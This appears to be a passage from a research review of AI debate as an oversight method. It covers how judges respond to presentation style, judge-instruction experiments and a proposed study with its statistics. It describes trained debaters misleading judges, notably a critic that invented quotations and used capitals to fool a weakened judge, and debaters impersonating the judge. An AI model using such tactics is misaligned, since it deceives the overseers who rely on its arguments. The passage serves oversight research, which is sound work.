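| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | Selecting drafts | Ratings when debaters wrote longer arguments, without fixing the content |
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Self-play training | No rewriting test; compared debater skill with judge accuracy |
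| Reedi and colleagues | Evolving instructions | Limited arguments to 150 words |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selecting solutions, critiques and replies | Compared extra debate rounds with extra thinking by the solver |
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Described the styles that emerged; limited critiques and replies to at most 150 words |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | No optimization | Limited turns to 100 words |

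### Changing the judge's instructions

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran an experiment that could be mistaken for a test of style. A proposer defends its solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic may agree or disagree. They did not train the debaters. Adding the critic made the judge more accurate in three of five debater-judge pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims itself.

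The judge's instructions included treating the proposer's defense as biased and working through an example before deciding. Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and reran a Qwen3.5-35B judge on the same programming debates. They report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones.

| What the judge read | With the skeptical instructions | Without them | Change |
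|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | +0.085 |
| Solution and proposer's defense | 0.692 | 0.774 | +0.082 |
| Solution and critic's first response | 0.846 | 0.847 | +0.001 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | +0.014 |

The skeptical instructions, which resemble a debiasing prompt, did harm when the judge heard only one speaker. Elasky and colleagues think the instructions pushed the judge to overrule correct solutions. With two speakers, the instructions had little effect.

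This doesn't show that a critic protects a judge from style, because the speeches stayed the same and only the judge's instructions changed. The score can also stay stable when individual verdicts change in opposite directions.

A stable judge's robustness also depends on why it is stable. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's score was always within 0.03 of the critic's own score. Those judges usually checked the solutions themselves, but they may also have leaned on the critic's opinion. Leaning on the critic is fine when nobody has trained it to win, but a critic rewarded for every rejected solution, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, could mislead such a judge.

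The pattern also varied between judges. Removing the instructions changed no score by more than 0.015 for a larger Qwen judge, but lowered the two-speaker scores by 0.055 and 0.062 for gpt-oss-20b. Part of that drop may have come from formatting, since the share of readable verdicts on full debates fell from over 99% to 87%.

### Whether audits predict losses to trained debaters

No published study appears to have audited a set of judges for presentation effects, trained debaters against them, and checked whether the audit predicted which judges lost accuracy. A judge with a large preference for jargon will probably do worse than one with none, but nobody has shown how well an audit score predicts a judge's accuracy after debaters train against it.

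Elasky and colleagues come closest to a predictive test. They recommend checking, before using debate, whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. These two conditions match the results in all five of their pairings. However, the researchers identified the conditions from those same pairings, and the conditions predict whether a critic helps, not whether the judge can withstand debaters trained against it.

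Among the eight judges that Yang and colleagues compared, accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts after an order swap had a correlation of −0.957. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both measures came from the same dataset and are linked by arithmetic. A judge that changes its verdict after a swap must be wrong in one of the two orders. An audit on ordinary speeches has no such link to accuracy against a trained debater.

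### A study that would test the prediction

A direct test would need four steps:

1. Choose many judges, including several debiased versions of the same model and some with a planted bias of known size.
2. Audit every judge on ordinary debates, and publish a prediction for each before training begins.
3. Train debaters against each judge from the same starting model, with the same questions and the same amount of training. Repeat each training run at least once.
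4. Have the trained debaters argue new questions with known answers, and measure the judge's accuracy and how far the speeches have drifted in style.

The researchers should measure the judge's accuracy when both debaters are trained and when only the debater defending the wrong answer is trained. Repeating the second test with only the debater defending the right answer trained would show whether training helps the wrong side more than the right one.

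To measure style drift, the researchers can count words, hedges, bold type and similar features before and after training. They should also read the speeches, because counts miss features that nobody anticipated, such as comments impersonating the judge.

The study needs many judges because each judge supplies only one data point for the correlation. To find an approximate 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *n* judges, the researchers convert it to

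*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

go 1.96/√(*n* − 3) either side, and convert the two ends back. For an observed correlation of 0.6, this gives:

| Number of judges | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 60 | 0.41 to 0.74 |

With ten judges, the uncertainty intervals are so wide that the audit might predict almost everything about the outcome or nothing at all. Even these intervals are too narrow if many of the judges are versions of the same model, because their results won't be independent.

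Noise makes the correlation between audit scores and training results look weaker. If 80% of the variation in audit scores reflects real differences between judges, but only 50% of the variation in training results does, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.38. Repeating the training runs reduces this problem.

A high correlation could also come from general ability. Suppose a judge's sensitivity to style has a correlation of 0.6 with the accuracy it loses to trained debaters. If more accurate judges are less sensitive (a correlation of −0.8) and also lose less (−0.7), the correlation that remains after accounting for initial accuracy is

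(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7)/√((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.09.

In that case, the audit would add almost nothing to an ordinary accuracy test. Including several debiased versions of one model helps check for this, because they can differ in sensitivity while having similar accuracy.

Training debaters against 60 judges would be expensive, but Arcadia Alignment's selection method offers a cheaper first version. A debater writes a large pool of speeches, and the judge scores them all. If the pool contains *N* speeches ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the chance that the best of *n* random draws is the speech with rank *k* is

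(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With ten draws from a pool of 50 speeches, the judge's favorite has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers can use these probabilities to calculate the expected accuracy and style of the selected speeches at any strength of selection, without generating more text.

The same pool also works for every judge, since only the scores change. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on speeches, including replies to the critics, and about $3 per question for each judge's verdicts. At those prices, 100 questions and 60 judges would cost roughly $50,000 for the speeches and $18,000 for the verdicts. The method needs judges that give a probability without reasoning first. It also can't find styles that the starting model never uses, so the researchers should run full training against some of the judges to check whether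 the cheaper method ranks them the same way.

### Auditing the trained debaters' own speeches

If a judge becomes less accurate after the debaters are trained, they may have found a style that sways it or learned to make false claims that are harder to refute. An auditor can test which happened by rewriting the trained debaters' speeches in plain prose while keeping every claim, including the false ones. The auditor should do the same with speeches from before training, in case plain prose by itself changes how easily the judge detects errors.

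The judge's accuracy might come out like this:

| | Speeches as delivered | Rewritten in plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 74% |
| After training | 62% | 71% |

Training lowered accuracy by 13 points on the original speeches but by only 3 points on the plain versions. Presentation would then account for about 10 of the 13 points. If accuracy after training had stayed near 62% on the plain versions, the auditor would need to look for invented evidence or misleading arguments instead. Rewriting one side at a time would also show which side gained from its style.

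The critic that fooled Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge invented quotations and put words in capitals. A plain version of its text should drop the capitals but keep the invented quotations. Otherwise, an error caused by the quotations will look like an effect of style. The usual checks still apply, including a claim-by-claim comparison and a control paraphrase, which should keep the trained debater's style. RATE is harder to use here because a model can't restore a style that nobody has been able to describe.

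This audit uses texts from the trained debaters, so it covers styles they learned that the original audit might have missed. It also avoids relying on a fixed set of ordinary texts, the limitation behind Lamparth and colleagues' theorem on bias substitution. The developer can then debias the judge against any new style, but the next debaters will train against a different judge and may find something else. After each round of debiasing, the developer should train new debaters and measure the judge's accuracy against them, since its accuracy on the old speeches could improve just because it has learned to recognize the old style.
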